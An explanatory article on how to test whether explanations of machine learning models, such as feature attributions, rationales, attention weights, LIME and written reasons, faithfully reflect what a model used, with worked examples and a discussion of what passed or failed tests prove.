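# Testing whether an explanation of an AI model is faithful: counterfactual and diagnostic tests and what they prove

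## What a faithful explanation is, and why it is hard to check

An explanation of a machine learning model's output is an account of why the model gave that output for a particular input. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what the model used to reach the output. Modern models do too much arithmetic for anyone to follow by eye, so researchers have built many methods that produce explanations, and others try to determine whether those explanations are true of the model. Faithfulness matters to anyone who acts on an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer trying to correct an error, who will fix the wrong thing if the explanation is wrong.

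### What the models compute

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and combines the vectors through layers of simple arithmetic to get a probability for each label. The model is a function f, the review is x, and f(x) is the probability of "positive". The parameters of f are fixed numbers that a program set during training, by adjusting them until the outputs matched the labels on a large set of example reviews. Training doesn't require the model to reach the right label the way a human reader would, so the model can rely on any pattern that goes along with the label in the training data.

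A language model is the same kind of function, with many more possible outputs. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To get a verdict on a review, a user supplies the review and a question, and the next few tokens are the verdict. If the user then asks for reasons, the same procedure produces those too.

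Whichever kind it is, the trained model whose output someone wants explained is the base model.

### Five explanations of one review

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reproduce a line from a film review: "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Suppose a classifier gives this line a probability of 0.95 for "positive". (The scores for this line, here and below, are invented.)

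A **feature attribution** gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. One simple method is to delete a word and measure how far the score falls. If f(x) drops from 0.95 to 0.60 without "brilliant", then "brilliant" gets 0.35. Other methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector. Either way, the nine words get nine numbers, which software usually displays as a heat map with the important words in stronger colour.

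A **rationale** is a subset of the input, without scores, presented as the basis of the output. Here it might be "brilliant and moving". The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the k words with the highest scores. A rationale can also be produced by training one model to pick the words and a second to classify from those words alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of test data for rationales, regard this second design as faithful by construction because the classifier never sees the rest of the review. The design limits which words the classifier could have used, but it doesn't show which of the selected words the classifier did use or why the first model picked them.

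**Attention weights** come from inside the model. Many text models, at some stage, merge a set of vectors, one for each position in the input (h₁ to h₉ for this line). They compute nonnegative weights α₁ to α₉ that sum to one, and form the weighted average α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₉h₉. If "brilliant" has a weight of 0.30 and "by" a weight of 0.03, the vector at "brilliant" counts ten times as much in the average. These weights look like a feature attribution, and Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, print heat maps of them over whole film reviews. But as DeYoung's group point out, earlier layers have usually mixed information between positions by the time the model averages the vectors. A large weight at the position of "brilliant" is therefore not the same as a large weight on the word itself, because the vector there may also carry a good deal of information about "performances"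 or "finch".

A **simplified model** imitates the base model near one input. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME represents the review as nine switches, one per word, all on. It makes many altered copies z by switching off random words, runs the base model on each copy, and records f(z). Then it looks for a linear model g, which simply adds up a weight for each word still present, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

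Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original review, and σ sets how quickly copies count for less as D grows. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps g short enough to read. The resulting g is a small model that makes its own predictions, and its word weights also serve as a feature attribution. If the base model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear g will fit it well, and Ribeiro and his co-authors say that a faithful explanation of this form may then not exist.

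The last form is **reasons written in words**, such as "positive, because the writer admires the acting". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts these by whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. If a model gives the answer first and then an explanation based on the input and the answer, the explanation comes too late to have influenced the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps first and then draws the answer from the input and those steps. The steps can influence the answer because the model reads them before answering, but they may not do so in a given case.

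### Faithful, plausible, accurate, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most later work starts from this distinction, though papers also use other names for faithfulness, most commonly "fidelity".

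An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose nearly all the training reviews that mentioned Peter Finch were favourable, and the classifier learned to rely on his surname. A heat map that highlights "finch" would then be faithful even though it looks silly, and one that highlights "brilliant" and "moving" would be plausible but unfaithful.

Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured a real case of the first kind. They trained a model's attention on human annotations and compared it with untrained attention on MPQA, a collection of texts annotated for opinion. In about 700 judgements, people found the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time, against 87.9% for the untrained ones. In direct comparison, they preferred the trained weights 34.7% of the time and the untrained ones 18.0%, and the rest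 were draws. Yet the trained weights were worse than a random search at finding the word with the most influence on the output. People were judging whether the highlighted words fitted the sentence, and they may well have been right about that.

The difference matters in United States law. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness.

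Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the model. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These words seem an implausible basis for telling the two subjects apart, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model could easily have learned to rely on it. The explanation was therefore very probably faithful, and it was useful because it showed that the classifier would be less accurate on posts from elsewhere. A method tuned to give explanations that people find plausible would have hidden this fault.

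Training a model to attend to the proper evidence may not make its explanations faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training methods meant to steer models away from a misleading shortcut and towards the intended evidence. One method could make models more robust when the shortcut changed, and more inclined to use the foreground, while lowering the measured fidelity of their explanations. A faithful explanation also doesn't show that a model uses the right evidence, since an explanation can closely track a decision process that relies on the wrong evidence.

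Usefulness to a user is the easiest of these properties to mistake for faithfulness, because it can be measured and sounds like the purpose of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a system displays a heat map over each input text. The map highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users are inclined to accept the output when they see "brilliant" and "performances" highlighted, and to reject it when they see two commas and a full stop highlighted.

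If the classifier is right on 80 reviews out of 100, a user who accepts every verdict gets 80 right. A user who reverses the verdict whenever the map marks punctuation gets all 100 right. The explanation system is therefore perfect by the standard of user performance, even though every map is false as a description of the model, which did not base its verdicts on the random words or commas marked. The maps carry information about whether the output is correct, which the user mistakes for information about how the model arrived at it.

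No one would build this system, because it would need to know in advance when the model is wrong. The paper calls the case extreme. But the argument also applies to less extreme cases, because any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Better decisions by users are therefore evidence of that correlation, but they don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

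Usefulness still matters. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates an explanation's measurable properties from how well it helps someone do a task, and notes that the same property can matter differently to different people. A loan applicant needs a list of changes with no false entries, since acting on a false one gains nothing. A scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions can weed out false entries and would be more troubled by missing ones.

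### No answer key

It is hard to check an explanation against what the model really did. A developer can record every number the model computes, but none of those numbers is labelled as a reason, and researchers have not settled what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two such processes. The full record of the arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it. Anything shorter leaves something out, and Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some reviews but not others.

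Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules forbid relying on people to supply the missing ground truth. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They can judge whether the explanation seems reasonable, but that is a judgement of its plausibility.

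The same rule applies when people made their judgements beforehand. ERASER includes 2,000 film reviews in which people have marked the passages that support the correct label. One of its measures divides the number of words that the model's rationale shares with the human one by the number of words that appear in either. Say the annotators mark "brilliant and moving performances" in the Finch line. The unfaithful rationale "brilliant and moving" shares three words out of four and scores 0.75, above the 0.5 that counts as a match. The faithful rationale "peter finch" scores zero. On a sample of 96 reviews, the annotators agreed well with the majority view (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this doesn't help because they were agreeing about the review, not the model. DeYoung and colleagues treat overlap with human rationales as a measure of plausibility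 and propose separate measures for faithfulness.

The second rule excludes human-provided "gold" labels, the correct answers to the task, because they reflect what people think the model should have done. An explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the mistakes are often what people most want explained. If the classifier calls the Finch line negative, a faithful explanation must show why it chose negative. An evaluation based on the correct label would look for evidence that the line is positive, so it would penalize an accurate explanation of the error.

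An answer key exists only when someone has built or altered a model so that the basis of its outputs is known in advance. For an ordinary model, the only evidence is indirect and comes from its outputs, which anyone can observe. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a working definition based on outputs, in which an explanation is faithful if someone who has read it can better predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The model's actual outputs on those inputs then serve as the answer key. This differs from the help the punctuation map gives, because the observer is trying to predict the model rather than get the right answer to the task.

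A false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose an observer is told that the classifier responds to praise of the acting, when it actually responds to the name "Peter Finch". The observer will correctly predict "positive" for the next admiring review of a Finch film. Only a review that praises someone else's acting, or one that criticizes Finch, would expose the mistake. The result of the test therefore depends on which related inputs the experimenter thinks to try.

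In most tests of faithfulness, an experimenter changes a word in the input, a sentence in the explanation or a component of the model, and checks whether the effect on the output matches what the explanation implies. To conclude from the result what the model used, the experimenter must assume some connection between outputs and reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions, mostly unstated, in the tests then in use.

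## What a passed or failed test proves

Suppose an explanation names "brilliant" as the main basis for the verdict on the Finch line. An experimenter deletes the word and expects the score for "positive" to fall. That expectation doesn't follow from the explanation alone. The classifier also has to treat the shortened line much as it treats ordinary reviews, and no other word, such as "moving", may make up for the loss. These are auxiliary assumptions, meaning anything besides the explanation's faithfulness that must hold for the test to give the expected result. Write H for "the explanation is faithful", A for all the auxiliary assumptions together, and R for the expected result. Every test of faithfulness then has the same form:

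If H and A, then R.

### What a failure refutes

If the score stays at 0.95, R is false, so H and A can't both be true, but we can't tell from this result alone which is false. The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have relied on "brilliant" in the full line and reached the same score through "moving" once "brilliant" was removed.

A failed test shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind the prediction is wrong, but it "does not designate which one should be changed", as the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He gave an example from optics. F. E. Neumann held that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of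 light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness by potential energy instead.

Duhem thought the problem was confined to physics, but the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. He argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of their other beliefs (*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Taken that far, the argument would protect every explanation from every test. Laudan replies in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that keeping a belief this way can be logically possible without being reasonable.

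Astronomers have twice defended Newton's theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In both cases they could check the assumption separately by looking for the planet. The experimenter with the Finch line can do a similar check by deleting "moving" alone and then both words together. If the score falls only when both are gone, it becomes much more credible that "moving" acted as a substitute. If the score never falls, the experimenter can no longer use that excuse.

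### How much a pass is worth

Logically, a pass proves less than a failure, because the predicted result can occur even when the explanation is unfaithful. How much a pass should raise confidence that the explanation is faithful depends on how often unfaithful explanations also pass.

Take a test that 90% of faithful explanations pass and 60% of unfaithful ones pass, and suppose that before the test an explanation is as likely to be faithful as not (a prior probability of 0.5). Out of 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations, 90 and 60 pass. A passing explanation is therefore faithful with probability

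P(H | R) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

Of the 50 explanations that fail, 10 are faithful, so a failure lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful to 0.2. If H and A together guarantee a pass, an auxiliary assumption was false in each of those 10 cases.

If 90% of faithful explanations and 60% of unfaithful ones pass a test, a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 0.5 to 0.6. A pass would leave the probability at 0.5 if 90% of unfaithful explanations also passed, and would raise it to 0.9 if only 10% did. The result also depends on the prior. An explanation with a prior of 0.1 reaches only about 0.14 after passing the original test.

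In the original example, a pass multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 4, so one failure outweighs three passes. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If all four rely on the same false auxiliary assumption, together they provide only about as much evidence as one test.

Explanations in this field often pass tests that are too easy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on heat maps for image classifiers. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters reset all the model's parameters to random values, which erased what the model had learned. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. People expect a heat map of a cat picture to highlight the cat, and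 these maps tend to do so whatever the model is using. Checking that a map looks right therefore gives almost no evidence that it is faithful.

A numerical test can also pass a false explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes a model's internal state in a sentence. The test gives the sentence to a second system, the reconstructor, and measures how well it can recover the original state. If the describer always used "the text is about France" for states that concern Spain, the reconstructor could learn what the sentence stood for and recover those states perfectly. The test measures how well the sentence identifies the state, and a wrong label used consistently does that as well as a correct one.

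The 60% in the example is the figure an experimenter needs most, but it is usually unknown. However, Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that compares tests by how often faithful explanations score higher than random ones.

### Three assumptions and three hard cases

Jacovi and Goldberg present their three assumptions as the working definitions behind other researchers' tests, and leave the debate over their merits for later.

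**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions (corollary 1.1), and that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own (corollary 1.2). The second corollary applies directly when the explanation is a small model, such as a short list of rules, because an experimenter can run both models and count how often they agree. For other explanations, people can read the input and the explanation and guess what the model decided.

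Two sorting programs show what is wrong with the assumption. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same output for every list of numbers. But given 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort places the 1 last, comparing it with 4, then 3, then 2. Merge sort sorts (4, 2) and (3, 1) separately, then merges (2, 4) with (1, 3) without ever comparing 1 with 4. So "the program compared 1 with 4" is true only of insertion sort. A method that reported this difference correctly would count as unfaithful under corollary 1.1.

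"If and only if" combines two claims, one of which is false. Identical reasoning leads to identical predictions, at least for a program without randomness. That is all corollary 1.2 needs to conclude that a rule list and the model reason differently if they disagree on a review. Corollary 1.1 needs the converse, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, and the sorting programs are a counterexample to it. Anyone who takes a rule list's perfect agreement with a model as proof that the model follows those rules also relies on this converse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. What they call explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values that follow from the explanation to closely match the model's own at each layer.

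There is a good defence of corollary 1.1 for explanations of how outputs depend on inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes as an axiom that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. The argument is that an attribution divides credit for the output among the input features, and this task doesn't involve how the network is built. This seems right. In both sorting programs, the same numbers in the list affect the first number of the output. So corollary 1.1 is sound for this kind of explanation but unsound for explanations of the steps between input and output. Attention weights belong to those steps, but people often take them to show how the input affects the output, which is partly why the dispute about them has been so hard to settle.

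Real tests also don't establish that two models agree on all inputs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a test by Ding and Koehn that compares a model's attributions with those of its distilled version, a second model trained to imitate it. Imitation is seldom perfect, so the two models may give different outputs for the same input. Agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence that two models compute the same function. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses circuits, which are selections of a model's internal connections meant to do a task on their own. A small circuit can match the full model exactly on one example while computing a very different function elsewhere. Adding connections can make the circuit match the model better overall but worse on that example.

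**The prediction assumption** compares inputs instead of models. It is the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

A classifier might call any review containing "finch" positive and decide all others by counting favourable and unfavourable words. It would call the Finch line positive because of the surname. If the surname were "firth" instead, it would still call the line positive, but because of "brilliant" and "moving". A faithful explanation would have to change completely, even though the inputs differ by one word and the verdicts are the same. The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a model can reach opposite decisions on similar inputs by the same rule, as when a lender's model that approves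 applicants with scores of 700 and above rejects a 699 and approves a 701.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, looked for cases like the Finch one in a trained model. Such tests had put attributions in doubt, so the team couldn't use them to detect a change of reasoning. Instead, they trained a rationale model on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. The model had an extractor that passed only about 20% of the words to a classifier. The team then searched for near-synonym replacements that kept the verdict but made the extractor pick different words. When they could change 10% of the words, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences. When they could change 20%, the share rose to 50.5%. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original, so the substitutions don't explain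 the result.

These percentages come from a search for the worst case, so they don't measure how often an ordinary rewording changes a model's reasoning. But researchers who use the prediction assumption to discredit explanation methods often search in the same way. One such attack, which Ju and colleagues discuss, changed fewer than 10% of the words on average and reduced the rank correlation between old and new attributions by over 20%. Its designers concluded that the attribution methods were fragile, but the model's reasoning may have changed instead. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because with two labels even random reasoning would give the same one half the time. Ju and colleagues suggest running such tests on models trained to resist adversarial changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps make the auxiliary assumption more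 likely to hold.

**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. It implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Tests that delete the words a heat map highlights depend on this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly decline to endorse.

It fails for an exclusive-or, a rule that depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", and positive otherwise, so "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive. Let the score be 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Adding "not" raises the score by 1 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 1 if "bad" is absent, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of "bad". If LIME fitted its linear model to the four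 combinations with equal weight, it would return a constant 0.5 and give both words a weight of zero, so the heat map would be blank on the only two words the classifier uses.

Deletion also fails here because of the linearity assumption. A rationale consisting of "not" and "bad" names exactly the right words, but the score stays at 1 when an experimenter removes both from "not bad".

### Is strict faithfulness possible?

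Critics of an explanation method usually look for one case in which it goes wrong and conclude that the method isn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this will always succeed and is therefore unproductive. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is an approximation of the model's reasoning, so it loses information.
2. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds two), there will be inputs on which explanation and reasoning differ.
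3. So no explanation method is faithful on every input.

The first premise is true of most explanations people would want to read, but not all. If the model is a small decision tree, which produces its output through a few yes-or-no questions, the list of questions and answers for an input can be all of its reasoning. A shorter description can also leave out steps that never make a difference, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it, and still fully describe how the output depends on the input.

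The second premise is less secure. If there are more reasoning processes than explanations, two processes must share an explanation, but that explanation can still be true of both. For example, "The verdict depended on 'brilliant'" can be true of a classifier that doubles the word's score and of one that triples it. Leaving something out is an error only if the explanation was supposed to be complete. The argument therefore works against explanations meant to reproduce the entire reasoning process, but it doesn't rule out short explanations that make limited, true claims.

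Jacovi and Goldberg also have an empirical reason for pessimism, which may be the better one. The boundaries between a model's labels are highly irregular, and researchers keep finding inputs near them on which explanations go wrong. We should expect exceptions to any short, broad explanation of a large model.

Their case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree still holds in practice, despite the gap in the argument. Under a yes-or-no standard, a method that is wrong for one review in two gets the same result as one that is wrong for one in a thousand. They would grade a method by task or by region of the input space, down to a single input, but leave the formal definition to others.

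Any such definition has to specify what the degrees measure. An attribution that is off by 0.01 on every review has the same average error as one that is exactly right on 99 reviews and off by 1 on the hundredth. A user who wants a rough picture of the model might prefer the second. If the cases were loan decisions, the applicant in the hundredth case would not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose the metric that defines precision. They think both choices depend on what the explanation is for.

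### Measuring faithfulness case by case

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, supply one such definition. Let f(x) be the model's label for input x, e(x) the explanation it comes with, and x′ another input, picked at random from those the system will meet in use. Two probabilities measure the faithfulness of e(x):

- **consistency**: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x;
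- **sufficiency**: the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′, whatever explanation x′ actually received.

Their example is a classifier that names the habitat in a photograph and explains "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Suppose that 100 photographs contain a zebra. The explanation is "contains a zebra" for 60 of them, all labelled savannah. The other 40 come with different explanations, and the classifier labels 30 of these savannah and 10 forest. For any of the first 60, consistency is 60/60, or 1, and sufficiency is 90/100, or 0.9. (This sufficiency is a probability, so higher is better. It is a different quantity from the measure of the same name in ERASER, a fall in the model's score, for which lower is better.)

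Averaging test results over inputs gives a score for the whole explanation method. The team trained a linear model on film reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words. The first marked the word with the largest weight in the model. The second, Anchors, searches for words whose presence keeps the prediction the same. The third marked the first word and the fourth marked every word, regardless of the model.

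| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three rows are in a sensible order, but the zeros in the last row are due to the test. Highlighting every word has a true score of 1 on both measures, because the full text determines the verdict. But no two reviews in the sample had the same text, so there was nothing to compare, and the estimator scores an explanation that occurs only once as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish a method with true scores of 1 from one with true scores of 0.5. Even for a decision tree with 2,048 possible paths that served as its own explanation, and so was perfectly faithful, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

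High scores can be just as uninformative. The paper proves that SHAP, a popular attribution method, has perfect consistency because its numbers always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same numbers must have the same output. But shuffling the numbers among the words would leave the total unchanged, and consistency would still be perfect. Right and wrong attributions therefore pass at the same rate, and a pass is no evidence about any single word.

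The scores also depend on the population the model is applied to. When the team divided census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). The measures are graded, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked, but a score from one population doesn't carry over to another.

Yeh and colleagues proposed a different measure, infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues set beside several others. It treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions about what happens when the input changes. For a change I to the input x, the prediction is that the score s will fall by φ·I, the sum of the attributions for whatever was altered, each multiplied by the size of its change. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

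E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The two definitions give different results for "not bad" and the exclusive-or classifier. Deleting either word lowers the score by 1, and deleting both leaves it unchanged. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best possible attribution gives each word 1/3 and has an infidelity of 4/9, or about 0.44. But the explanation "contains both 'not' and 'bad'" has a sufficiency of 1 in Dasgupta's sense, since every review with both words is positive. Its comprehensiveness, the fall in the score when the named words are removed, is 0, which looks like a total failure.

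None of these numbers is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a rationale or an attribution doesn't by itself specify a claim about the model. A rationale might mean that its words are enough for the verdict, which is true here, or that the verdict would change without them, which is false here. Until someone chooses one of these meanings, H in "if H and A, then R" isn't a definite hypothesis, so a test result can't count for or against it.

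## Removing or keeping the inputs an explanation names

DeYoung and colleagues proposed one score for whether the model needed a rationale's words and another for whether those words would have been enough. Let s(x) be the model's score for the label it chose, R the words in the rationale, x∖R the input without those words, and x_R those words alone. Then:

- **comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x∖R)
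- **sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x_R)

The Finch line scores 0.95, and its rationale is "brilliant and moving". If the other six words alone score 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the three rationale words alone score 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the model would have been less confident without the words the explanation names. Sufficiency tests the claim that it would have been about as confident with only those words. Both measures use the model's confidence in its original label, such as "positive", even if the model would now choose "negative". Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the words were removed, which is strange if they were its reasons. Negative sufficiency means that it became more confident when only those words were left, which is less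 strange because the rest of the input may have contained evidence against the label.

### When an explanation names one of two causes

Suppose an input contains the words A, B and C. An OR model outputs 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. An AND model outputs 1 only if A and B are both present. Both models ignore C, and both output 1 for this input.

In the OR model, deleting A leaves B, so the output stays at 1 and the comprehensiveness of {A} is 1 − 1 = 0. Keeping only A also gives 1, so its sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. In the AND model, deleting A gives 0, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 0 = 1, the best possible score. But keeping only A also gives 0, so sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible score.

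| Rationale | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation {A} names a real cause in both models. But in the OR model, it scores the same on comprehensiveness as {C}, an irrelevant word, because B alone is enough to produce the output. In the AND model, it scores the same as {C} on sufficiency, because A has no effect without B. So a bad score on one measure can't distinguish a partly correct explanation from a worthless one. Using both measures helps, since {C} fails both in each model and {A} fails only one. The full rationale {A, B} gets perfect scores in both models, so these scores don't show whether the model needed both words or just one.

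Backups are common in ordinary text. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves two others to support a positive verdict. Shanklin and colleagues describe two patterns in lending. If a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score only in combination, correcting either one removes the whole penalty, but if either is enough for the penalty, correcting only one changes nothing. In the second case, an applicant who learned of only one factor might fix it, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the lender had made it up.

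The same thing happens with components inside a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses experiments that overwrite a component's internal values with values from another run. In some language models, when an experimenter disables a component that helps produce a name, a backup component starts doing its job. One study found that backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, calling a component "the" mechanism because it is sufficient to change the output, when others might be equally sufficient.

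An experimenter could settle such cases by testing every combination of inputs. Three words have only eight combinations, but the nine words of the Finch line have 512, and a review of 100 words has more than 10³⁰. In practice, the experimenter has to choose which removals to try, and that choice affects which explanations do well on the test.

### Predicting the size of the change

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines infidelity as the average squared difference between the drop in the model's score that an attribution predicts and the drop that occurs when the input is changed. If the change is to delete words, the predicted drop is the sum of those words' attributions. The experimenter chooses which changes to average over, so the measured infidelity depends on that choice.

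In the OR model, deleting A, deleting B and deleting both lower the score by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. No attribution can predict all three changes, since A and B would each need a value of 0 but their values would need to add up to 1. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a family of tests that compare sums of attributions with changes in the output. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best attribution gives each word 1/3 and has an infidelity of 1/9. In the AND model, the same deletions each lower the score by 1, and the best attribution gives each word 2/3, again with an infidelity of 1/9.

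If the experimenter deletes only one word at a time, an attribution of zero for both words has an infidelity of 0 in the OR model, so a blank heat map gets a perfect score. If the experimenter only deletes both words together, any two numbers that add up to 1 get a perfect score in either model, including 6 for A and −5 for B. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to make their numbers add up to the total change pass this kind of test trivially.

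Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient is best for infinitesimal changes. Occlusion, which scores each word by how far the output falls without it, is best for single deletions. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added, are best for a particular weighting of groups of words. Low infidelity is therefore evidence that an attribution predicts the effects of the chosen changes well, and a ranking of methods by infidelity depends partly on which changes the experimenter chose.

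### One word at a time

Many tests delete one word at a time and check whether deleting words with larger attributions changes the model's output more. Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion always gets a perfect rank correlation on such a test, because its attributions are the changes the test measures. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a less strict measure, the share of inputs on which changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Even this measure fails on the OR model, because deleting either A or C alone changes nothing.

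The size of a change also leaves out its direction. A word can matter a great deal because it counts against the verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test of polarity, meaning whether a feature that the explanation marks as supporting the output really does support it. The experimenter takes the feature x* with the largest explanation weight w(x*), ignoring sign, removes it, and records the fall in the model's score:

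ΔC = s(x) − s(x∖x*)

The explanation fails the test if w(x*), the weight of the input it ranks highest, and ΔC, the drop in the model's score when that input is removed, have opposite signs. For example, it fails if "brilliant" has the largest weight and that weight is positive, but removing the word raises the score for "positive".

The team tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets covering six tasks, from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. They removed features in three ways and averaged the results. The table shows the share of explanations that failed, both for attention weights and for three variants. The variants multiply each weight by all or part of its gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small increase in that weight.

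| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | VQA 2.0 image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
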